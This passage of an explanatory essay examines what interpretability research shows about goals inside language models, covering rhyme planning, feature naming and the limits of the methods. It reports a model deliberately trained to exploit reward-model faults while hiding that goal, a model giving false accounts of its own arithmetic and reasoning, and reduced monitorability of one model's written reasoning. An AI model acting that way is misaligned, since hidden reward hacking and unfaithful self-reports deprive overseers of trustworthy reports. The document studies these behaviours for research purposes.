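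This is better evidence of a goal than the cheese channels, because the state comes before the result, and when researchers change it, the model writes a different line that leads to a new ending. Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as working backwards from a goal. A more cautious reader could call the state a forecast of how the line will end, which the model uses along with everything else on the page. Nothing in the poem about books made "green" a likely ending, so "green" would have been a poor forecast until the model wrote a line to fit it. But a network that only wrote words to fit its own forecasts would also have ended the line with "green".

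To help decide, an experimenter could test for persistence by forcing an awkward word into the middle of the line and seeing whether the model still found a way to finish with "rabbit". Even if it did, the goal would last for only one line. The researchers found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the researchers' features may have missed the plan.

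### A goal that researchers had put there

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a language model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. Developers often use a second network, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers during training. The language model was first trained on invented documents describing faults in reward models, for example that they give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Its trainers then rewarded it for exploiting some of these faults and penalised it for mentioning them. It went on to exploit other faults described in the documents, which it had not been rewarded for exploiting. When asked for a poem, for instance, it tended to add a verse about the poem itself.

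One feature in the model responded to descriptions of the faults. It was active in all 100 short conversations tested, whatever the topic, but in only one when the researchers removed the conversational format from the same remarks. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. In replies about law schools, the same change cut the share that advised calling the emergency services from 42 to 6 per cent.

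The model's use of chocolate had a different main cause. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate" mainly because of a direct link between recipes and chocolate, although the features for the faults also contributed. The model seems to have learnt both a general strategy of pleasing reward models and a particular habit of adding chocolate to recipes, and its answer about soup would look the same whichever one produced it.

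Of the three cases, this one gives the best internal evidence for a goal. Verses about poems and advice about emergencies have little in common except that, according to the documents, reward models score them highly. But the researchers knew what to look for, because the goal had been put there on purpose. They would find it much harder to recognise a goal nobody had guessed.

### Names that assign a purpose

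Although the definition of mechanistic interpretability excludes explanations by purpose, researchers still refer to purposes when they name a model's parts. TIME says the researchers identified the rhyming feature's "purpose" by suppressing it. Suppressing a feature shows what it contributes to the line of verse, which is a function in Cummins's sense. On a selected-effects theory, the feature is *for* rhyming only if training kept it because it helped with rhymes, and the experiment does not show that. To test this, researchers would have to track the feature across training checkpoints.

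A name can also misdescribe what a feature does now. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that makes the model *less* likely to say "Austin", although it is active just before the model is likely to say it. Someone who knew only when the feature was active would probably call it the "say Austin" feature. The researchers suspect, but are not sure, that such features regulate the model's confidence. "Camouflage" can be a mistaken name in the same way. Only an experiment can show whether a green chameleon on a green leaf has changed colour to hide, even if it looks as if it has.

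Other names are too narrow. One feature seemed to be for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a citation, it helped the model get from a journal's volume number to the year 1995, and the researchers confirmed by experiment that the feature affected the year. "For arithmetic problems" would therefore have been too narrow a name, although "for adding" still fits.

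The label given to a feature inside a model can also be too specific. When the researchers activated a feature they had labelled as the word "rabbit" while the model was writing a poem about rain, the line ended with "a timid hare", so the feature may have been closer to an idea than to a word.

Calling a channel a representation also involves purpose, because a representation must be able to misrepresent. When researchers edit a cheese channel and the agent walks to an empty square, the channel is wrong about where the cheese is only if its job is to track cheese. If its job were to mark whatever gives it a high value, including a researcher's edit, it would never be wrong. Calling the edited activation a mistake therefore requires a view about what the channel is for, which cannot be determined from the activations alone.

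### What a model can report about itself

A model's explanation of how it works may be false, although asking for one is easier than studying its internal workings. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, another computed that its last digit was 5, and combining the two results gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method people usually describe, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learnt to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learnt to add by a separate process.

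Reasoning that a model writes out before answering can mislead too. In another test, the user asked for a difficult calculation and suggested a final answer. The model appeared to show a calculation, but internally it had started from the suggested answer and worked back to a figure that would produce it. OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. However, OpenAI noted in its safety overview that its evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

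In work published in July 2026, researchers looked for the internal states that a model can put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that these states form a distinct set. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the researchers' tool picks out the concepts a model is ready to express by measuring how each activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the states in a band of layers in the middle of the network. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them with the thoughts that people can describe, control and reason with, rather than the unnoticed processing that controls posture.

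If the claim holds up, it could help researchers judge when to trust a model's account of itself. In the addition example, the rough estimate of 92 is presumably outside the reportable set, because the model left it out of its explanation. But a state that a model can put into words isn't necessarily a goal. For example, a model answering a question about Dallas may be ready to say "Texas" without having any goal that involves Texas.

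### How much these methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts, judged by their own impression whether an insight was satisfying, and say that even their successes capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, so the figure does not mean that they can explain a quarter of what the model does. It also dates from March 2025 and concerns a small model, so it is a poor guide to what researchers can now do with larger ones.

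Some of the method's gaps are important. It does not trace why a model attends to one part of a text and not another. In the difficult calculation, it showed how the model used the suggested answer, but not why the model used it at all. Lindsey and colleagues warn that searching a model for dangerous reasoning and finding none would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, since they could easily have missed it.

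An explanation of the network alone can also leave out part of what guides the agent's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that people mostly deal with systems that combine a network with other software, and sometimes include several networks. Suppose an agent keeps its current aim in a file of notes and rereads it before each step. A researcher who looked only inside the network might find the instruction to consult the notes, but not the aim.

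Another problem is that two incompatible explanations can both seem to succeed. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case that Wu and colleagues noticed in 2024. Two research teams studying the same task had proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model, and both mechanistic explanations looked valid.

This can happen because an experiment rules out only explanations that predict a different result. When editing a channel sends the maze agent to an empty square, the channel could mean "the cheese is here" or "go here", since both readings predict the move. Only a case where the agent ignores the marked square would distinguish them.

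A very strong edit can also cause errors, because it may make the network use a mechanism it does not normally use. To make Claude 3.5 Haiku give a synonym when the prompt asked for an opposite, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the "synonym" features at six times their usual strength. The model gave suitable synonyms in three languages, which would be surprising if the edit had merely disrupted it. But getting the same result at the usual strength would be better evidence of how the model normally works.

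Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend explanations that predict new results and are hard to adjust to fit results that contradict them. Someone who believes that the maze channels mean "go here" could say that another part of the network sometimes overrides them. That might be true, but until somebody finds that part, "the cheese is here" explains the same results with fewer assumptions.
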